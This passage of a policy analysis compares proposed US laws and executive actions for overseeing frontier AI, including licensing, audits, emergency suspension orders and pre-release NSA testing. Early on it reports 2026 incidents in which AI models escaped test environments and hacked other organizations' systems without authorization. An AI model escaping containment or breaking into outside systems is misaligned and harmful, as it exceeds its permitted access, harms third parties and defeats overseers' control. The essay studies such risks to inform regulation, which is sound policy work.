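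Anthropic and Meta had similar failures. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside evaluators and got into the systems of three organizations without authorization. At Meta, a misconfigured test gave a model internet access, and the model hacked another company.

The OpenAI incident also prompted narrower bills. On July 23, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, another House bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

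All of these escapes happened during testing, so the pre-release approval that S.4214 requires would have come too late to prevent them. They are better evidence for controls on training and testing than for approval before release, and a containment rule like Subramanyam's would address the failure more directly than a freeze would. Sanders responds that the companies admit they don't fully understand their own technology, so it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced.

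The sponsors also accused the companies of ignoring their promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay releases if its models outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar commitments. This complaint became somewhat less convincing within weeks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged that month to slow development and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Casar's objection to voluntary commitments still applies, since a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it wants. Some of the companies' staff agreed with him, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

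### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, could accept a pause lasting years but opposed the September bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure what a model can do. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, an AI safety advocate, that would in effect require a license before training, with a very high bar. A developer could build a more powerful system once it had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that it could control the system.

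Marcus was responding to the first summary, and the later text partly addresses his objection. Casar also emphasized that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". But under the permanent ban, a developer still could not apply for permission, even if it could prove that its superintelligent system was safe. Aguirre's wording is better on this point because it gives companies a reason to solve the safety problem.

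The think tank ITIF (2026) argued that advanced AI already brings tangible benefits, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. The July escapes weaken the claim about risks, because agents have now broken into other companies' computers, though this is a long way from a catastrophe. The claim about benefits is harder to answer, because a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations might be very useful to medical researchers, and patients would be among those harmed by a delay.

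Of the two bills, the data-center freeze would cost investors more. At $2 an hour per chip, a 20-megawatt data center with 16,000 chips would bring in about $280 million a year. The owner of a nearly finished building would lose that income while Congress debated electricity bills and union wages. The sponsors reply that data centers also impose costs on their neighbors, and that more than 100 communities had already passed moratoriums.

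Opponents also expect development to move abroad, above all to China. S.4214's export ban partly addresses this, since a company that moved could not take new American chips with it. But the bill would not stop an American developer from renting chips already installed in another country. The September bill would have the new department work with the State Department on an international ban. Casar acknowledged that some people in the tech industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The September bill would still require American developers to stop on the day it became law, even if the negotiations took years.

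## Federal testing and blocking powers without a license

Sanders and Casar would stop frontier development until officials are ready to judge it. Other 2026 bills would let developers keep training and releasing models while the government gathers more information about their work and, in some versions, intervenes. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed of these bills. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would send new models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The White House already runs a voluntary testing program and has restricted two models without any new law.

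The idea of federal oversight without a license is about as old as the licensing plans. In July 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models, and McKernon, Glasser and colleagues developed a more detailed one the following year. A registry alone doesn't show officials whether a developer's precautions work or give them a way to intervene. The 2026 bills are meant to fill one or both gaps.

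### The June draft and its licensed auditors

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it exempts any company that had $50 million or less in revenue the year before, so a lab funded by investors could train a model far above the threshold without having to report anything to the government.

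Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they measure catastrophic risks, protect their model weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these requirements closely track state laws. All covered developers would publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

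The draft would require a license only for auditors, issued by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, called an "independent verification organization," twice a year. The auditor would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The auditor would have to assess the precautions against each of the three kinds of catastrophic risk the draft lists: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control.

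The June draft would not let any official forbid a release. The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the rules, seek fines of up to $1 million a day, and ask a court to order compliance. Since large developers must follow their own frameworks, a court could presumably stop a company from releasing a model that it should hold back under its framework, though a company with a vaguer framework would be harder to stop.

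The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the Center for three years, compared with the $50 million in the Romney-Reed bill. Under its confidentiality clause, no government could regulate an activity using information that a company gave the Center about it, yet the same section has the Center refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General. A developer would surely cite the clause in its defense.

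The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bar would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The office described frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft's audit and reporting rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

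The draft's frontier rules put no duties on compute suppliers. Cloud companies would not have to identify anyone or check for a developer's license, which the draft does not create. The Center would support voluntary guidelines on data-center security, and a separate section calls for a report on the security of model weights, data centers and open-source software.

### The FRONTIER Act

By July 22, the draft's frontier rules had become a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

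| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report by the time of each release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
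| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed auditor for continuing assessment, with reports at least every six months |

This partly closes the gap for labs with no revenue. Such a lab would now be in the lowest tier and would have to report if someone stole its weights or it lost control of a model. But it would publish a report on a model only when releasing it. If it kept the model for internal use and nothing went wrong, the government might never learn that the model exists.

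The FRONTIER Act would give companies less discretion than a simple disclosure law, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for their safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms made models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

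Under the registration rule, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a current statement and paid a fee. The statement contains only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts. Unlike a license, the filing needs no approval, so a developer can file and carry on even if its safety practices are poor. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers.

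The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year. The rule covers only companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so the fine alone wouldn't deter them much. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction.

The audits are more demanding, although the auditor's verdict is mostly advisory. If an auditor finds a very large developer's precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe how it has responded or will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The auditor then has a week to say whether that is enough. The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, and the developer can keep selling the model in the meantime. A bad report would embarrass the company, which must publish a redacted copy, and would give the government grounds to look more closely.

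The bill would give auditors a reason to report problems. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor verified failed to meet the standard, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. However, victims could sue a licensed auditor only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Developers would choose their own auditors, so they could avoid the strictest ones. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors are independent of the industry.

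### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers training and internal use as well as release, whereas the Romney-Reed bill would have let officials prohibit only a model's release. An order under the FRONTIER Act can also reach new models trained largely on the outputs of the suspended one.

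The Secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger is too close. The Secretary would then issue a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. Suppose the developer receives an order on March 1. It has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order lapses on April 15, which would leave five days after that deadline to issue a final order and keep the restrictions in place. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly with new findings each time.

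Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose about six weeks to a mistaken order before a judge considered it, and if the Secretary let the order lapse, a judge might never consider it. The bill limits the damage by barring a second provisional order on the same facts. Letting the government act first is reasonable because an escaped model could do harm within hours, but some later review of lapsed orders would make the power harder to abuse.

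Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. These penalties could also apply to cloud companies, although the bill gives them no routine duties. An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. If the Secretary suspended a training run and sent a copy of the order to the data center's owner, the owner would risk these penalties by letting the run continue.

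A judge would have to decide whether renting out chips counts as acting in concert, but continuing to supply chips for a run after learning that the government had suspended it probably would. Unlike a license check, this would not require the chip owner to find out who its customers are or whether they have registered, and the owner could rent chips to an unregistered developer without breaking the FRONTIER Act. Its only obligation would come from a government order about a particular developer and model.

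The preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiration date. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The audit category includes catastrophic-risk requirements to get "approval" before training or releasing a model, so a state probably could not create its own frontier license. But the clause covers only obligations on AI developers, so a state could apparently still put duties on cloud companies, as California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have done.

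### Giving new models to the National Security Agency

Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, included the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S.5061, in a package of AI bills in July. Warner's office (2026) says it would set up a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce.

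PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill, adds that developers would hand over the model's weights and details of how it runs, and list the model in a public registry. The U.S. Senate (2026) text would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with members chosen by officials including the institute's director, the Secretary of Commerce and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency.

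The 21 days give officials time with the model before it is public, which the Romney-Reed bill didn't clearly provide. But King & Spalding stresses that the developer would not need approval or have to make changes. If the NSA discovered on the tenth day that a model could break into power stations, it would have 11 days to persuade the developer to wait or to find another law that applied. If the NSA found nothing, or never tested the model, the developer could release it on schedule.

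A developer that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, and courts could set a higher amount. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a company with a popular product might earn back quickly. The bill would also create a second complete copy of every new frontier model. The NSA has experience keeping secrets, but the copy would still give foreign spies another target.

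Warner's bill would let the NSA test the actual model but not stop it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model but would have no general right to demand it for testing, and would depend heavily on auditors and the developer's own reports. A law combining the two would come close to the Romney-Reed bill, with a firm waiting period and a power that extends to training.

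Other members of Congress wanted only disclosure or proposed different plans. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill from June, would have officials decide which developers must report incidents, using thresholds that could be based on capabilities rather than compute. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

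### The Senate talks

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, negotiated a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, during part of 2026. The talks centered on a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Courts usually consider whether a company took reasonable care only after someone has been hurt. The negotiators discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce ask for proof of reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could then check for reasonable care before any harm occurred.

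The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block certain models, with federal courts involved. The timing of the court's involvement matters because if officials have to persuade a judge first, the developer may release the model while the judge is deciding. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials issue the order first and the developer has to challenge it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

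Gold reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week, but her next story, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), described a dispute over how far it should go. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

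On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to happen "during a lame duck", the period between the November election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That period must end by January 3, 2027, so even a quick agreement in December would leave very little time for committee work and votes in both chambers.

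### Testing by executive order

Without waiting for Congress, the executive branch used Executive Order 14409 to create a voluntary framework under which companies can submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to King & Spalding. The firm thinks the executive branch might later require some form of review before launch.

Officials' treatment of particular models is harder to predict from the order. On August 4, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask how it judges whether a model threatens national security. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, called the standards opaque and the government's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard". As members of the opposition party, the senators had reason to put it harshly,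 but the administration had already gone well beyond voluntary testing in June, when it used export law to keep non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

This is not legally a license, because a developer that declines the voluntary tests breaks no rule and can release its model. But a developer that expects the government to restrict the model after release may well wait for informal approval. If officials don't respond, the release is delayed, just as it would be under a license. The developer also lacks the protections a decent licensing law would provide, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. The public has little protection either, because a president can relax an informal system without telling anyone.

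Export law makes this kind of pressure more credible. If a company could not reliably tell which of its users were US citizens, an order to exclude foreigners could force it to withdraw a model from everyone, at least temporarily. This makes the practice more like a power to block individual models, except that nobody outside the government knows for certain what would trigger it.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict this practice by making the emergency order the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But the clause might not cover the June directive. If the government argued that it was keeping a technology away from foreigners, not responding to an imminent catastrophe, a court could find that export law still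 applied. An administration that preferred to act informally would have a strong incentive to give that reason.

### Whether these powers come early enough

The argument for stopping short of a license is that officials would get most of the information they need without delaying ordinary releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would also have to manage risks and protect their model weights during training, and the Secretary could halt a run that became dangerous. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, although she wanted improvements to the text.

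Supporters of licensing answer that testing at release is too late to prevent theft or loss of control during training. The July 2026 escape, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover, shows the problem. Warner's bill would not have required the company to give the NSA models it was not yet releasing. The June draft would have given OpenAI 15 days after the discovery to report the escape, so officials might not have heard about it until four weeks after it happened. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have shortened that to about two and a half weeks.

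Even then, the Secretary could have issued an emergency order only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Breaking into a few companies' servers might not have qualified. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly criticizes the bill for letting the government "see a lot" but act only on large events. For smaller incidents, officials would need a lesser power, such as requiring a developer to fix its test environment before continuing.

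Requiring a license before training might not have prevented the escapes either, because officials could have approved the run after reviewing the lab's plans for the model without examining the network where the lab would later test it. But a license would let inspectors make proper isolation a condition of starting. An emergency order can come only after someone notices the danger, and in July even the developer did not notice for days.

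Theft is a better reason to act early, because nobody can recover stolen weights. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to adopt a plan for securing their weights, but gives them at least 90 days after they first qualify as large. A fast-growing lab could finish a training run in that time, and labs below the revenue threshold would never need a plan. A license could require good security before a developer starts using its chips, but it wouldn't protect the weights if officials approved weak plans or never inspected the site.

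Both bills from Obernolte and Trahan also depend on developers identifying themselves. Neither would require cloud companies to report large training runs, so a whistleblower might be the only way for officials to learn that a developer had ignored the law. The June draft would have protected employees who reported violations, with reinstatement and double back pay for those who lost their jobs. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection.

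Some groups want more than either bill offers but do not ask for a license by name. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition welcomed the companies' recent voluntary transparency commitments but said they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". It asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

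The FRONTIER Act partly meets these requests, since its licensed auditors would also assess internal use. But they would report on the company every few months and would not have to examine each model before its developer used it. If Congress required every model to pass such an examination before even internal use, developers would need permission at the end of training, and the testing requirement would become a license.

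## The case against licensing frontier AI

A license would let officials act before a model escapes or is stolen, but critics think the harms would outweigh that benefit. They argue that it would protect the largest companies from competition, outlaw open-weight models, restrict speech, and slow American developers while foreign ones carry on. President Trump formally sided with them in his executive order of June 2026, which rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) pointed this out after the administration restricted a new model despite the order.

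### Capture by the largest companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Licensing is prone to it because the paperwork costs a start-up roughly as much as it costs a large company, and because officials who know less about the technology than the applicants will rely on the applicants for advice. A company that has a license also benefits from keeping the requirements expensive for everyone else.

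Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed licensing in a 2023 AI as Normal Technology article, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They expected it to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, which they thought could make AI more dangerous. When thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw in it exposes them all. If most employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it rejects once may be rejected everywhere they apply. The few remaining companies would also have great influence over what chatbots can say, and could dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

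An agency that lacks expertise is easier to capture. Anna Lenhart, a researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the Blumenthal-Hawley framework but doubted that one body could know enough about everything from self-driving cars to housing, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that an AI "super-regulator" could clash with agencies that already have a role. It favors incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a much larger staff. In the law review article behind the brief, Ho, Neel Guha and others (2024) add that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible and computer scientists propose fixes that may be illegal.

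Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would spare small developers, and an example in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports this. Falcon, one of the most capable open models of 2023, took 60 days to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, that is about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a quarter of the level at which the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have required registration and 1/400 of 10^26. Reaching 10^26 operations on H100s rented at $2 an hour each costs about $140 million. Even a $5 million license application would add less than 4% to that cost.

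The objection is much stronger against the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which had no compute threshold and would have required facial recognition start-ups to get licenses. But a high threshold leaves more of the industry unregulated. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licensing especially insufficient if it covers only efforts above a certain scale. A threshold also doesn't help challengers that want to compete at the frontier, since they would need the same license as OpenAI.

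Conflict-of-interest rules, such as bans on owning AI stocks or on lobbying soon after leaving the agency, stop officials from profiting by being lenient with a company. But they don't help when officials honestly believe what the industry tells them because they have no other source of information. Higher salaries and independent testers would help more with that problem.

Experience with drug licensing is mildly reassuring, because small biotechnology companies still take new drugs through FDA review despite the enormous cost of clinical trials. However, an approved drug usually gets years of legal protection from copies, and none of the AI proposals would offer a licensed developer anything similar to repay its costs. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, also warn that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would fit frontier AI badly in some areas.

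### Open weights

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a license that required them to monitor users, prevent dangerous modifications or shut the model down would rule out open-weight releases, even if the law did not mention them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that computer security has generally improved when many outsiders could look for flaws. They wanted academics and nonprofits to build and test the best models alongside companies. The Biden administration accepted part of this argument when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, BIS let developers publish open weights without a license because the benefits "currently outweigh the risks".

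By 2026, open weights also had powerful corporate supporters. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes an industry letter in their favor with 77 signatories, including AMD, GitHub and SpaceX. OpenAI and Google signed a day late, while Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Google and OpenAI's signatures fit poorly with the simplest version of the capture argument, which holds that the leading labs want regulation to get rid of open competitors. But signing a letter commits a company to little, and chip makers such as AMD benefit when more people run their own models.

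One reply is to license open releases by degrees. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness is "neither all or nothing" because a developer can release some components of a system, such as its training code, and keep others, such as the weights. The Romney-Reed framework of April 2024 would similarly have let officials approve low-risk models for open release. These compromises are less useful to companies that want to run a model themselves than to researchers who want to study how it works, because those companies need the weights.

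Mowshowitz replies more bluntly that a ban on the most dangerous open models is the intended result. Advocates of open weights consider the lack of control "a feature rather than a bug", so he sees no compromise that would both satisfy them and work. He accepts that anyone who sees little catastrophic risk in future models should oppose every version of the Center for AI Policy's bill. The main disagreement is about whether the models are dangerous at all, which better drafting can't resolve.

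*The Once and Future Fable 5*, a post on LessWrong, argues that defenders need the better model first. If attackers get it on the same day, they can do a lot of damage before software companies have fixed the flaws it finds. The post also cites Yo Shavit's point that a ban would need cooperation from China and other countries to stop the threats that worry its supporters. Without that cooperation, a US ban would only delay open release until a foreign lab published a comparable model. A few months' delay could be very useful for repairing software, but it would do much less against a model that helps someone design a pathogen, because people can't be protected from a new pathogen that quickly. A sensible license might therefore allow open release once equally capable weights were already available elsewhere.

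The practical loss at the frontier may also be smaller than the principle suggests. According to the same post, a company with a leading model normally wants to charge for it, so few developers would want to give one away.

### Licensing as a restraint on speech

American courts presume that prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it occurs, are unconstitutional. Governments once controlled the press through licensing, so requiring a license to publish a model looks suspect if the model counts as speech.

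The closest precedents come from the fight over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export law required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it, and the department refused, even for his academic paper about the program. Bernstein sued, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel said it was not deciding whether the same protection covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

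The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. Other courts still followed its logic. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that source code can be speech but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

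Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are generally not protected speech because they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and their main use is to tell a machine what to do. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain how it works. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but expect courts to protect training algorithms and the text that people produce with a model. Scher works at MIRI, which favors strict limits on AI, so their warnings about legal obstacles are somewhat more credible.

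Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, begins with the listener's First Amendment right to receive ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that if people have a right to receive ideas from a hostile government, they also have a right to receive them from a chatbot. He adds that a company makes editorial choices, as a newspaper does, when it chooses its training data and guardrails. He also cites *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), in which the Court rejected a Texas law requiring a license to recruit workers to a union.

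In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and criticized the defendants for not explaining why a model's words are speech. The case later settled. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers or a model's weights are speech.

Barthold's argument seems stronger against a license to release a model than against a license to train one, because a model that doesn't exist yet has no audience. Even Rozenshtein accepts that restricting the release of weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model. He thinks this would rarely matter, since most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights.

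### What a constitutional license would look like

Courts do allow some licensing of speech. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that judges look for: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A rule that applies regardless of what the speech is about, such as a limit on the time or place of a parade, does not need all of them.

Tests for dangerous answers are hard to describe as content-neutral, so a court might apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think a license could survive strict scrutiny, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. A rule about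 help with biological weapons would be easier to defend on this basis than one about losing control of AI, a risk some judges may find too abstract. The Romney-Reed bill's narrow focus on weapons and cyberattacks would help it in court.

An outright ban is legally riskier than a license because it comes closer to the restraint the Supreme Court rejected in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The government could not show in that case that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A district judge did block a magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

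The burden of proof is a serious problem for drug-style licensing. Gary Marcus's 2023 proposal and the Center for AI Policy's first bill both put it on the developer. If courts treated releasing a model as protected speech, officials would probably have to show quickly that the model was dangerous. A license with those safeguards would work much like a short waiting period in which officials could block a release.

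Winning the speech argument outright could also backfire on developers. *The Once and Future Fable 5* predicts that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use existing models, the government would try to prevent companies from training advanced ones at all.

### Official discretion

Opponents also argue that Congress would give officials too much power. The Constitution lets Congress delegate rulemaking as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

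These rulings are a strong argument against creating a license by executive order. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to require one. The rulings are a weaker argument against the proposals in Congress, because a statute that plainly requires a license would give an agency that authority. Vague terms would still cause the agency trouble. If a law required a license for "frontier" models without defining them, a judge would decide what the word meant and could ignore the agency's view.

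Ordinary rulemaking is also slow. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a major proposal, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take seven to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule, while the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, but then companies would have less warning and less chance to object.

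The export order against Anthropic shows how officials can use discretion. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a letter requiring a license for foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality and withdrew both models for everyone within hours. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it usable as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the flaws exposed were minor and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too.

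The letter's legal basis was thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the letter's breadth unprecedented and says it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

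Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with safety filters whose settings the department had reviewed in private. speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* objects that the review had no published standard and that there was no way to challenge its result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that the administration had "effectively established a licensing regime".

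Anthropic had reason to suspect that officials held a grudge against it. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk in February, and the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) found for the company on its First Amendment claim against the government. The same officials could plausibly use a licensing law to punish a company they disliked, especially if the law let them consider an applicant's reputation.

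Rozenshtein draws the opposite lesson, arguing that if the government is going to switch models on and off anyway, Congress should give it standards and a process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism. A statute with firm criteria would be better than a secret letter, but the independent oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted would now answer to the president. *The Once and Future Fable 5* reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court let presidents fire the heads of independent agencies for any reason, except at the Federal Reserve.

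### Conditions on hardware

A licensing condition on hardware is more likely to survive a court challenge than one on software. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all, and a data center's locks and customer records express no ideas. Because the hardware permit in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill concerned security and customer checks, it would be easier to defend than the bill's permits for weights and deployment.

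Existing law may even reach some suppliers. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce materials to national defense. Advanced chips might count as scarce, unlike model weights, which anyone can copy. Mark and Scher think that, on a generous reading, the government could use the act to make cloud companies refuse customers it has not vetted. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for the government, not to keep them from other people, so a court could easily reject this use.

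Applying a restriction at the data center would still leave some free-speech problems. In *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold cites, the Supreme Court refused to hold a bookseller strictly liable for the contents of every book in his shop, because that would lead him to stock fewer books and reduce what his customers could read. A court could reason similarly if officials denied chips to developers whose models gave answers they disliked. If judges struck down a training license, any requirement that cloud companies check for that license would also end.

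### Competition with China

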